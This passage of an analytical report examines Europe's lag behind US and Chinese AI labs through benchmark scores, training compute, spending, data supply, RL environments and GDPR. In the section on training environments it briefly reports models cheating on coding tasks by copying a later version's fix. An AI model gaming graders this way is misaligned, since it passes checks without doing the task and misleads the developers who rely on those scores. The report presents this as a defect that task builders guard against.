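Chinese models have trailed US models by seven months on average since 2023, but they started further behind than Mistral. The largest gap Epoch AI found was 14 months, in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. In the September data, the best Chinese model as of July 2024 was Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, which scored 125.3, two points below Mistral Large 2. The margins of error overlap, but Europe was at least level with China that month.

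The lead lasted eight weeks, until Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B scored 129.1 in September 2024, slightly above even the November update of Mistral's Large 2. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, was only 1.1 to 4.3 months behind the American frontier. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.0 and was 5.0 to 6.4 months behind. Mistral's Medium 3.5 came out eight days later with a score that Chinese models had passed in July 2025. By then, Europe was nine to eleven months behind China.

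Between June 2024 and April 2026, the best Chinese score rose by almost 14 points a year, about as fast as the American frontier, while Mistral's rose by 8.5. The frontier's acceleration alone therefore can't explain Europe's lag. It meant that a developer improving at its old rate would fall further behind, but Chinese developers sped up with the frontier, helped by cheaper ways of following a leader.

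China also has more companies that can do this. In the year between Medium 3 and Medium 3.5, four of them (DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai) together set nine new Chinese records. If one company had a slow half-year, another usually had something new, whereas Europe had only Mistral.

Counts of notable models also show that Europe makes fewer attempts than the United States or China. Between 2024 and 2025, China's count doubled to 30 while Europe's fell from three to two, and Europe's share of the three regions' total fell from about 5% to just over 2%. A change from three models to two means little by itself, and the counts for the two years come from different sources, Negele and colleagues and Stanford HAI, which may define Europe differently. But with so few attempts, Europe is unlikely to have a recent model near the frontier at any given time.

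Meta, a large American company, also fell far behind. It was 19.5 months behind the frontier in February 2026, according to the same estimate that put Mistral 17.8 months behind. Its highest-scoring model at the time was Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, which scored 133.0, less than Mistral Medium 3. In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark, which scored 152.6 and cut its lag to between 4.6 and 6.0 months. This shows that a developer can recover from a lag of a year and a half, but not that Mistral could do the same, because Meta has far more chips and money than any European developer.

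### Where Large 4 stands

Medium 3.5's lag kept growing through the summer and had passed 20 months by October. Mistral then released a preview of Large 4. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* reports that the preview scored 38 on version 4.3.2 of the Artificial Analysis index, the highest score of any model from outside the United States and China. At least five open-weight Chinese models scored higher.

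| Model | Country | Index score, v4.3.2 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi MiMo-V2.6-Pro | China | 46 | $0.13 |
| Z.ai GLM-5.3 | China | 45 | $2.01 |
| Moonshot AI Kimi K3 | China | 44 | $2.00 |
| Z.ai GLM-5.3-Flash | China | 42 | $0.25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | China | 39 | $0.27 |
| Mistral Large 4 preview | France | 38 | $1.13 |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Luna | United States | 38 | $0.07 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (August) | China | 36 | $0.67 |

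OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 52.7 on the same version, according to Journal du Net's *Code, finance, français, cybersécurité... On a testé Mistral Large 4*. Large 4 is therefore more than 14 points behind the American leader. Astra had shared first place with Claude Fable 5.1 when Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.3 in September.

GPT-6 Luna, a cheap model in OpenAI's range, matched Europe's best model, Large 4, at about one-sixteenth of the cost per task. Large 4 cost more partly because it used 200 million output tokens to complete the index, against a median of 81 million. The Chinese model MiMo-V2.6-Pro has about as many parameters as Large 4 but scored eight points more, so size doesn't explain the gap with the Chinese models.

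Large 4 is still a big improvement on Mistral's earlier models. On version 5.0.1 of the index, Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* gives Medium 3.5 a score of 5, the preview of Large 4 a score of 25 and the final version 26. Three more weeks of training also cut the model's time per task from almost 40 minutes to 20. The preview scored 38 on version 4.3.2, but that version is easier, so the final model's 26 does not represent a decline.

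Two Chinese models have scores on both the Artificial Analysis index and the ECI, which allows a rough conversion from the first to the second. DeepSeek V4 Pro, in its August version, has 36 and 155.2, and Kimi K3 has 44 and 157.3. Interpolating linearly between them gives Large 4 an ECI of about 155.7. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro was slightly below that in December 2025, and GPT-5.3 Codex slightly above it in February 2026. Large 4 would then have been eight to ten months behind at its release, about as far as Medium 3 had been. On this estimate, the gap was less than half as wide as on the day before the launch and at least a third narrower than when Medium 3.5 was released, but still about twice as wide as in July 2024.

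The real ECI score could well be lower. The ECI probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and Large 4 did poorly in the science part of the newer Artificial Analysis index. Its coding results are also uneven. Journal du Net reports that it scored 61.7% on DeepSWE, a test of agentic programming, compared with 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, it scored 22.7% and GPT-6 Astra scored 59.6%. Tom's Hardware reports 27% for Large 4 on that benchmark, still less than half of Astra's score.

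Mistral has better results in specialised work. In Journal du Net's figures, Large 4 scored 15.8% on a benchmark of legal tasks from the company Harvey, ahead of Kimi K3 at 12.9% and GPT-6 Astra at 5.4%. In financial analysis it was about a point ahead of Astra. Its 82% on CyberGym, a cybersecurity test, was the highest of any model, but this is weak evidence of its distance to the frontier, because GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored close to zero after declining tasks on safety grounds. On the two other tests in the same cybersecurity index, which both American models attempted more fully, Large 4 scored lower than either.

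The frontier has advanced since the launch. The best ECI score rose from 166 in mid-September to 173 in Epoch AI's early December listing. At 14 points a year, that rise would have taken six months, but it took less than three. Revisions to the index may account for part of it, and one short interval doesn't establish a new trend. If this faster pace holds, Mistral's next model will have to improve by more than Large 4 did to keep the same lag.

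## How much computing power each model generation takes

Developers have improved frontier models largely by using more computing power for each one. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six times. At the fivefold rate, it doubles every 5.2 months. Over the whole period, it has risen by a factor of roughly 10,000.

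This trend follows the largest training runs at each date, but in 2025 the largest runs stopped producing the best models. The compute a developer needs to compete therefore depends on more than the size of its largest run.

### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Epoch AI fitted separate trends to the number of chips, the length of training runs and the speed of each chip for the largest models since 2018.

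| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× | about 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53× | about 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | about 27% |

Extra chips, which contribute a factor of 1.69, account for about 40% of the growth. Because the three factors multiply, each one's share is its logarithm divided by the sum of all three logarithms.

The split is approximate. Total training compute in this older dataset grew 4.2-fold a year, but the three rates multiply to only 3.6, because developers disclose chip numbers for some models and training times for others. For models with all three figures, the product grows 4.3-fold a year. Among only the five largest models at each date, the share of growth due to extra chips rises to 48%. Developers may also have increased their chip utilization by about 10% a year, but only 22 models have the data to check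 this, and Epoch AI leaves it out of the split.

A developer can increase the computation used to train a model by buying or renting more or faster chips, or by training for longer. Longer training keeps the chips from other work for months but needs no extra hardware, so it is the easiest way for a small lab to make up for a small cluster, though only up to a point.

### Why very long runs don't pay

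Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a certain date. An earlier start gives the run more time, but it also commits the developer to older chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, the useful compute from a run of length L that ends on that date is

useful compute ∝ L × e^(−gL)

The best length for a training run is 1/g, where g is the continuous annual growth rate of effective compute per dollar. Epoch AI assumes that the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold a year and that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. Together, these multiply effective compute per dollar by 4.05 a year, so g is ln 4.05, or 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Given the uncertainty in both rates, the 90% interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months.

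With the same numbers, a run of six months or a year yields only about 6% less useful compute than a run of the ideal length, while a three-month run yields a third less. Most of the benefit of a longer run therefore comes in the first six months. Mistral trained Large 4 for roughly two months, so it could have tripled the raw compute on the same chips by training for six. Useful compute would have slightly less than doubled, because the longer run would have started with older methods, and Mistral would have had fewer chips for customers and experiments in the meantime.

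The calculation assumes that progress is smooth and that a developer can't change or extend a training run once it starts. In practice, a developer can add new chips partway through or give a finished model more reinforcement learning, so nine months is more a guide than a hard limit. Frontier training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020 and should reach nine months around May 2027, although the interval for that date runs from August 2025 to September 2029.

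### Estimates for individual models

The table combines compute estimates from two Epoch AI datasets with ECI scores from late 2025. The figures for GPT-4.5 and Claude Opus 4 come from an older Epoch AI list, in which rough estimates are labeled "low-precision".

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | likely | 125.8 |
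| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | speculative | 130.0 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | likely | 138.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | likely | 141.6 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | low-precision | 137.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | speculative | 143.1 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | speculative | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | speculative | 150.0 |
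| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | unknown | – | 154.0 |

Some of these numbers rest on very little evidence. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the main evidence was a comment from Anthropic that training cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", which Epoch AI converts to between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Other figures are inferences from benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tested that method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average and 4.6 for DeepSeek-V2.

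The table's figure for GPT-4.5 is one of these inferences and is probably too low. Better evidence from Epoch AI about the hardware suggests that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second. If the chips ran at 30% of that speed, the low ends of both ranges give 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the high ends give 4 × 10²⁶. Even the lower result is above the figure in the table. A reasonable middle estimate is 2 × 10²⁶, about three times the estimate for GPT-5.

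Almost no training compute figures are public for 2026. In September, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, then 14 months old, as the largest known training run, though larger runs may have gone unreported. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on closed frontier models is limited after early 2025, so the trend of fivefold growth per year is an extrapolation for the most recent models. If the largest run had grown at that rate since Grok 4, it would have reached about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026.

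### Does every generation need more?

In 2025, higher-scoring models did not necessarily take more compute in their final training runs. xAI released Grok 3 and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet a week apart in February. Grok 3 took about ten times as much compute and scored three points lower, although the comparison favours Claude because its score includes its reasoning mode. By these estimates, Grok 4 took nearly eight times as much compute as GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored 2.6 points higher. Even if GPT-5 took five times its estimated compute, it would still have used less than the estimate for Grok 4.

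The compute used for the largest training run grew almost fourfold a year between GPT-4 and Grok 4, but the compute used to train the top-scoring model grew only about 1.6-fold a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Mistral's Large 2 matched GPT-4 in training compute, so a European lab had already completed a final training run with about a third of the compute OpenAI later used for GPT-5, the best model of August 2025.

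GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because of the shift from pre-training to reinforcement learning. Until September 2024, most developers spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). With the new methods behind reasoning models, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, and a model could reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. For example, Epoch AI illustrates that $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of ordinary post-training give the same result as $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new kind. Epoch AI based the factor of ten on limited data, and it varies between benchmarks.

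OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5, which was already large. But a large model is slow and expensive to run, so each reinforcement learning experiment takes longer. OpenAI also needed more training tasks than it had. It was under pressure from Anthropic, whose models had been better at coding, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI chose to push post-training as far as it could on a smaller model and release the result by August.

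That saving was available only while post-training remained a small part of total training compute. By one estimate, developers have been increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. If post-training starts at 1% of pre-training compute, two such increases make the two equal, and a third raises total training compute more than fivefold. Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that this pace couldn't last much more than a year, and that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5.

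OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a year later. The announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits large investments in pre-training and reinforcement learning. This fits the forecast, but the announcement doesn't state how much compute was used. The drop in compute from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 looks like a pause in the growth of final training runs, caused by a method that needed less compute and ending once developers had exhausted its savings. A European lab could have used the same method in 2025 with a fairly modest cluster. It is less likely to find a comparable saving in late 2026, when the leading models already rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

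It is also somewhat unclear what counts as a model's training compute. A developer may use a large model to write training data for a smaller one. Counting only the smaller model's training run makes it seem to have needed little compute, even though it couldn't exist in that form without the larger one.

### Final runs, research and serving users

While OpenAI's final training runs shrank, its spending on compute for research and development kept growing, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. That projection was probably too low, because TechSpot reports that $10.59 billion of OpenAI's 2025 research and development spending went to Microsoft alone, presumably mostly for computing.

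Most of this compute goes into work that customers never see, such as testing ideas on small models before using them in a large one, generating synthetic data, and training models that the company never releases. Denain and Wu (*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, 2026) measured the share spent on the final training runs of released models, using reported figures for OpenAI and stock-market filings from the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai.

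| Company | Spending period | R&D compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu estimated how many operations went into each released model and converted them to dollars, assuming that an hour on one chip costs $1.50 to $3. They matched each spending period with the models released about a quarter later. Final runs may account for a larger share of computation than of spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a carefully prepared final run.

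The cost of the final run therefore understates what a lab must spend to enter the market. For every dollar these companies spent on final runs, they spent between $3.40 and $9.40 on other research compute. A lab that budgeted only for the final run could not pay for experiments or failed attempts.

Companies behind the frontier might avoid some of this experimental work, since they can see which ideas worked for the leaders, and would then devote a larger share of their compute to final training runs. MiniMax does, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and MiniMax's falls to about 12% when its video models are excluded. Three companies are too few to show whether the pattern holds. The absolute amounts are more encouraging for newcomers, because all of MiniMax's research compute cost less than 3% of OpenAI's.

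Serving users takes much of the rest. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, a little over a quarter of its compute spending. This excludes what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. By 2025, the split between research and inference was roughly even, as OpenAI served around a billion users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

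OpenAI's audited accounts don't show such an even split. In 2024, research and development cost $7.81 billion and the cost of revenue was $2.65 billion, according to Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. In 2025 the amounts were $19.18 billion and $7.5 billion, TechSpot reports. But research and development normally includes salaries, and the cost of revenue may not include all the computing for people who use ChatGPT free. The accounts are therefore a better guide to the growth in both kinds of spending, which more than doubled, than to how OpenAI divided its chips.

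Anthropic has moved the other way. It spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. At most 27% of that went on serving paying customers, and at least 66% went on training, research and its own staff's use of Claude. A year earlier, serving accounted for at most 44% of a much smaller total. Revenue grew 14-fold over the year while serving costs little more than doubled, partly because Anthropic had less capacity than its customers wanted. Spending on training, research and internal use rose about fivefold, though some of the internal use was ordinary office work rather than investment in the next model.

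### The total a lab has to work with

A developer can move chips between these uses, so its total stock is a better guide to what it can attempt than the size of its last training run. Epoch AI estimates the five American labs' stocks at the end of 2025 in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

| Lab | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval |
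|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The OpenAI figure is the best supported because OpenAI has disclosed its electrical capacity, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. OpenAI's computing power grew faster, about 17-fold, because newer chips do more work for the same electricity. For Google DeepMind and Meta, outsiders have to guess how much of the parent company's hardware goes to the AI lab and how much to advertising, recommendations or cloud customers.

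SpaceXAI had the smallest stock of compute of the five labs but probably carried out the largest known training run. OpenAI had almost three times as much compute and built a better model with a much smaller final run. A large stock of compute lets a lab run many experiments at once, which helps it find methods that need less compute in the final run.

Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 chips for two months, which comes to around 230,000 chip-days. Two years earlier, OpenAI used between 3.6 and 16.5 million chip-days to train GPT-4.5. Mistral's chips were probably newer and faster, but not by enough to make up the difference.

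### The largest sites and how long they take

The largest known AI data centre in November 2026 was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. That is almost as much computing power as OpenAI had in total less than a year earlier. Epoch AI had previously listed an Amazon campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest. That campus serves Anthropic, has around 700,000 H100-equivalents and draws about 1.1 gigawatts. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million by January 2028. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, or about 100,000 H100-equivalents.

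The size of a single site matters because the chips in a training run exchange results constantly, and this is slower between distant buildings. In 2025, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gave the shortage of large enough sites as one reason very large pre-training runs had become rare. Only xAI was thought to have a large enough site, so its competitors would have had to link several data centres, losing some efficiency, and tie up their chips for months.

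Colossus 2 has loosened this constraint. If all its chips worked on one model for 100 days at 30% of peak speed, they would perform about 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, almost eight times the estimate for Grok 4. At that rate, reaching the 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP that the trend implies for December 2026 would take a little over four months. However, SpaceXAI can't use the whole site for its own models because it rents part of it to Anthropic.

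Building a gigawatt site takes about two years. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest training runs will use about 25 times as much compute by the time the site opens. A newcomer that designs a site around today's largest model would therefore start far behind the frontier, unless growth slows or the newcomer can reach the same capability with much less compute.

A newcomer can also rent computing power, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for nearly all of theirs. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic took over all of Colossus 1, a site with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, in 2026. Renting avoids the construction time but not the wait for capacity. Anthropic buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and pays more per unit when it needs extra at short notice, according to Tom's Hardware. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by around 30% in the first months of 2026,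 which Epoch AI attributes mainly to demand from Anthropic and OpenAI.

### What would slow the growth

Longer training runs will be the first source of growth in training compute to end. They currently multiply compute by 1.4 a year, and without them fivefold annual growth would fall to about 3.6-fold, unless developers add chips faster.

Adding chips faster within one site looks difficult. From Colossus 2 in November 2026 to Hyperion in January 2028, the capacity of the largest known site should grow about 2.2-fold a year. Known training runs are much smaller than the sites could support, so developers have some spare capacity. Once they use it up, further growth at the old rate will require distributed training, in which several data centres work on one model.

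Chip supply is a broader limit. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. OpenAI has been quadrupling its computing power every year, which it can do only by taking a larger share of the world's chips. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20% of the AI compute in operation, and the five American labs used less than half, according to Epoch AI.

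Epoch AI gives the example of two companies that together hold 20% of the world's computing power. If they quadrupled their compute each year while the world's stock tripled, their share would reach 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. From then on, they could grow only as fast as chip production. To keep up fourfold growth, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from around $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

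Money doesn't seem to be the immediate constraint. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic's expansion to argue that the largest labs can finance their growth for now. Epoch AI's latest figures show no slowdown, with compute spending rising fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Shortages of good training data and reinforcement learning tasks could slow the growth of training runs even while developers have chips to spare.

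Hardware is also improving in ways that operation counts don't measure. Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing power grew 2.6-fold, because inference speed also depends on memory and the links between chips. Reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, so training could benefit from these improvements even if the growth in training compute slows.

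A slowdown in compute growth would slow the frontier that a European lab has to catch, but it wouldn't necessarily make chips easier to get. If growth slows because OpenAI and Anthropic already use most of the world's compute, a newcomer will compete with them for the rest. If a shortage of data or useful tasks limits training first, more capacity may be available to rent, and a smaller developer would have a better chance of catching up.

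## How data needs changed, and what Europe can draw on

Training sets have grown along with training compute. Epoch AI finds that the training sets of language models have grown 3.7-fold a year since 2010. The largest sets have grown more slowly in recent years, by about 2.5-fold a year between OpenAI's GPT-3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.

| Model | Release | Training set (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 0.37 trillion |
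| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 1.4 trillion |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4.9 trillion |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 15 trillion |
| Qwen2.5 72B | September 2024 | 18 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 15 trillion |
| Qwen3 235B | April 2025 | 36 trillion |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 16 trillion |
| GLM 4.5 | August 2025 | 23 trillion |

The GPT-4 figure is an outside estimate, and Epoch AI's list ends in August 2025. The list also gives 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, more than six times the figure for a smaller model that OpenAI released the same day. That number looks like an artifact of calculating tokens from compute, so it is safer to ignore it.

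### The stock of public text

In 2022, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues forecast in *Will we run out of data?* that developers would exhaust high-quality text by 2026. In 2024, they moved that date back, partly because developers had learned to train on the same text several times (Fortune, 2024). They estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to be using all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028.

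The estimate starts with the indexed web, the part covered by search engines. It has about 250 billion pages with 7,000 bytes of plain text each, or roughly 440 trillion tokens at four bytes per token. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, Villalobos and colleagues arrive at 510 trillion, with a 95% interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion. They think a developer can use only 10 to 40% of this text without making the model noticeably worse, which leaves 50 to 200 trillion tokens. Training on that text repeatedly has the effect of perhaps three to five times as much text, though each pass helps less. For example, keeping a fifth of the web and counting it three times gives about 300 trillion tokens. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion for this adjusted total.

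The forecast has held up so far. It assumed training sets would grow 2.4-fold a year, and the largest published set grew by that factor between Llama 3 and Qwen3, which came out a year later. At that pace, the largest set would reach 300 trillion tokens in autumn 2027. But none of the later models in the table used more text than Qwen3, and Stanford HAI's 2026 survey still puts leading runs at tens of trillions of tokens. The forecast period has therefore begun, but there is no sign that any developer has used up the stock.

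Token counts have also become a poorer test of the forecast because training sets now include text generated by models. Alibaba says it used earlier Qwen models to generate trillions of the tokens in Qwen3's training set. The forecast also excludes images and video, which Villalobos and colleagues estimate would add roughly 300 trillion tokens for images and 1,350 trillion for video.

When models were trained mainly on web text, a European lab could collect nearly the same material as an American one. But each lab has to make or buy its own supply of the newer kinds of data, as Kourabi and Patel (2026) point out in *RL Environments and RL for Science*.

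### Text written by models

Synthetic data is training data that a model generates. A developer might have a model turn a technical manual into questions and answers, or write worked solutions to mathematics problems. A program or another model then scores the results, and the developer discards the bad ones. Without this filter, the new model would train on the first model's mistakes.

Generating training text takes compute. Generating a token needs only the forward pass, so it takes about a third as much arithmetic as training a model of the same size on that token. But if the developer keeps only one token in six, generating the text takes twice as much arithmetic as training on the tokens it keeps. Filtering takes additional compute, especially when another large model scores the text.

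Negele and colleagues conclude that Europe's shortage of computing power also limits its supply of data. Any chips Mistral uses to generate training text are unavailable for training models or serving customers. Models suitable for generating the text are less scarce than chips, since a European lab can download strong Chinese ones.

### How a training environment works

Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and the startups that supply them, describe how developers set up the checkable tasks that reinforcement learning needs. The model works in an environment, which is a simulated workspace such as a folder of code with a command line or a copy of a website. Each task has an instruction and a grader, usually a program or another model, that scores the result. In a copy of Airbnb, the model might have to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates,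 and the grader checks its answer.

Coding environments are in the greatest demand. Kourabi and Patel use the public project SWE-rebench to show how a developer can build them automatically, and they expect the big labs to work similarly.

SWE-rebench starts with 450,000 proposed changes to open-source programs on the code-sharing site GitHub. It selects changes that the programs' maintainers accepted, that describe the problem properly and that add or alter automatic tests. A language model reads each project's files and writes instructions for installing it. The system then installs the program in an isolated container and runs the tests before and after applying the human programmer's fix. It keeps a change as a task only if at least one test fails beforehand, all the failing tests pass afterwards and the fix breaks nothing else. This leaves 21,336 tasks, fewer than 5% of the original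 changes.

A developer who needs more can plant bugs in working code. Another project, SWE-smith, does this by having a language model introduce subtle errors or by making simple automatic edits, such as removing a loop. It keeps a bug only if the bug makes at least one existing test fail.

During training, the model gets the broken program and a description of the problem, but not the fix. It tries repeatedly to repair the program, and the tests score each attempt. If all the attempts fail or all succeed, there is nothing to compare, so the model learns nothing. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks that the model solves at least 2 or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. A lab might drop a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

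Models can also cheat. In a carelessly prepared coding task, a model can look up a later version of the program and copy the fix. Interviewees consistently said resistance to such cheating was the most important mark of quality, and one founder said achieving it took many rounds of testing.

Office work is harder to turn into tasks automatically. Engineers build the simulated spreadsheet or customer database, but accountants, doctors or lawyers have to design realistic tasks and write model answers and marking schemes. According to Barber and Denain, finding these experts is easier than managing them and checking their work, and suppliers struggle to produce more tasks without lowering quality.

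### What labs pay for it

Barber and Denain collected typical prices from their interviews and from published estimates.

| Item | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| One task | $200–2,000 |
| An unusually complex software task | $20,000 |
| A copy of a website | $20,000 |
| A high-quality copy of a product such as Slack | $300,000 |
| Computing power used to train on one task | $2,400 |

An exclusive contract costs four to five times as much as one that lets the supplier sell the same material to other labs.

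The figure for computing power comes from Mechanize, a company that sells environments. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* uses it to argue that labs should buy fewer, better tasks and pay much more for each. Mechanize has an interest in that conclusion, but the reasoning is sound, because a lab that saves a thousand dollars on a task may waste more than that in chip time if the model learns nothing from it.

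DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. At the prices in the table, a European lab would pay $5 million to $49 million for that many tasks and about $59 million for the computing power. It could save most of the purchase price of the tasks by extracting them automatically, as DeepSeek did, but it would still need the computing power.

The largest labs spend far more. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. OpenAI expected to spend $500 million on training data in 2026, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*. These sums are small beside the cost of chips. Tom's Hardware calculated from Anthropic's filing that the company spent at least $5.93 billion on computing power for training, research and internal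 use in the first half of 2026. At that rate, $1 billion a year for environments would be less than a tenth of that spending.

Much of the money goes to human experts. Mercor, an American company that recruits them for AI labs, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from model developers. It pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to the experts, as 茄子 (2026) reports in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*. Mercor also needs a lot of computing power, and says it spends three times as much on running models as on salaries, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*.

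Labs outside the US can also buy from these suppliers. The six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with US data-labelling companies, according to a Forbes estimate in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, though this covers more than environments. Kourabi and Patel believe that Moonshot AI and Z.ai are customers, and that the environments they bought greatly improved Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. Mistral could presumably buy from the same companies, except for material sold exclusively to other labs, but it would also need staff who can run reinforcement learning at scale. One founder told Barber and Denain that trailing labs more often use tasks for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good solutions, because large reinforcement-learning systems are hard to build.

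### Europe's own sources of data

Europe has no consumer platforms comparable to those of the large American companies. Negele and colleagues note that US companies hold huge amounts of user-generated content, interaction logs and cloud data, much of which they can reuse under their existing terms of service. Platforms also help with training environments. Google owns Docs, Sheets and Maps, so it doesn't have to build copies of them, and it can see how hundreds of millions of people use the originals. Kourabi and Patel think internal politics has kept Google from making full use of this advantage.

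European governments hoped that industrial data would make up for Europe's lack of platforms. The EU's 2020 data strategy relied on high-quality records from sectors such as manufacturing and health. Negele and colleagues find that this data remains fragmented and little used. The Commission now plans Data Labs and shared "data spaces" to bring it together.

In its policy paper *European AI: A playbook to own it*, Mistral AI proposes that companies pool pseudonymised data in return for computing time or a tax credit worth 30% of the data's value. It also proposes a central archive of public-domain books, speeches, art and research. The archive would help with smaller European languages but would do little for programming or office work, where the leading developers are now concentrating their training.

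Pooled records also have to be turned into training tasks. A million maintenance reports from a factory may teach a model the vocabulary of machine repair, but reinforcement learning needs an environment in which the model can act and a reliable way to tell whether it acted well. Negele and colleagues say that Europe will need considerable AI expertise to turn its datasets into such environments. European software companies could help. Environment builders already build copies of programs from SAP, the German business-software company, and Barber and Denain consider product companies the natural partners for building environments around their own software. A European lab that worked with SAP could get realistic tasks without copying the software first.

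### Data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to training data that contains information about identifiable people, as any large collection of web pages does. Its purpose limitation rule means a company can't freely reuse data it collected for one service to train AI. The company needs a legal basis for the new use. Companies usually rely on "legitimate interest", which doesn't require consent, but the company must show that it needs the data and that its interest outweighs the interests of the people concerned.

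The right to erasure is technically hard to apply to a trained model. What the model learned is spread over many parameters, so there is no separate record of a person to delete, as there is in a database. Data minimisation, the principle that a company should process no more personal data than it needs, is also hard to reconcile with training, which works best with as much text as possible.

In June 2024, Meta paused its plans to train on European users' data after complaints from NOYB, an Austrian privacy group, and an intervention by the Irish regulator. The EU has since become more permissive. In December 2024, its data protection authorities jointly accepted that legitimate interest can justify training, depending on the case. Meta went ahead in May 2025, using public posts by adults who had not objected. That November, the Commission proposed amending the GDPR to confirm that developers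 can rely on legitimate interest, as part of its Digital Omnibus package.

### Copyright

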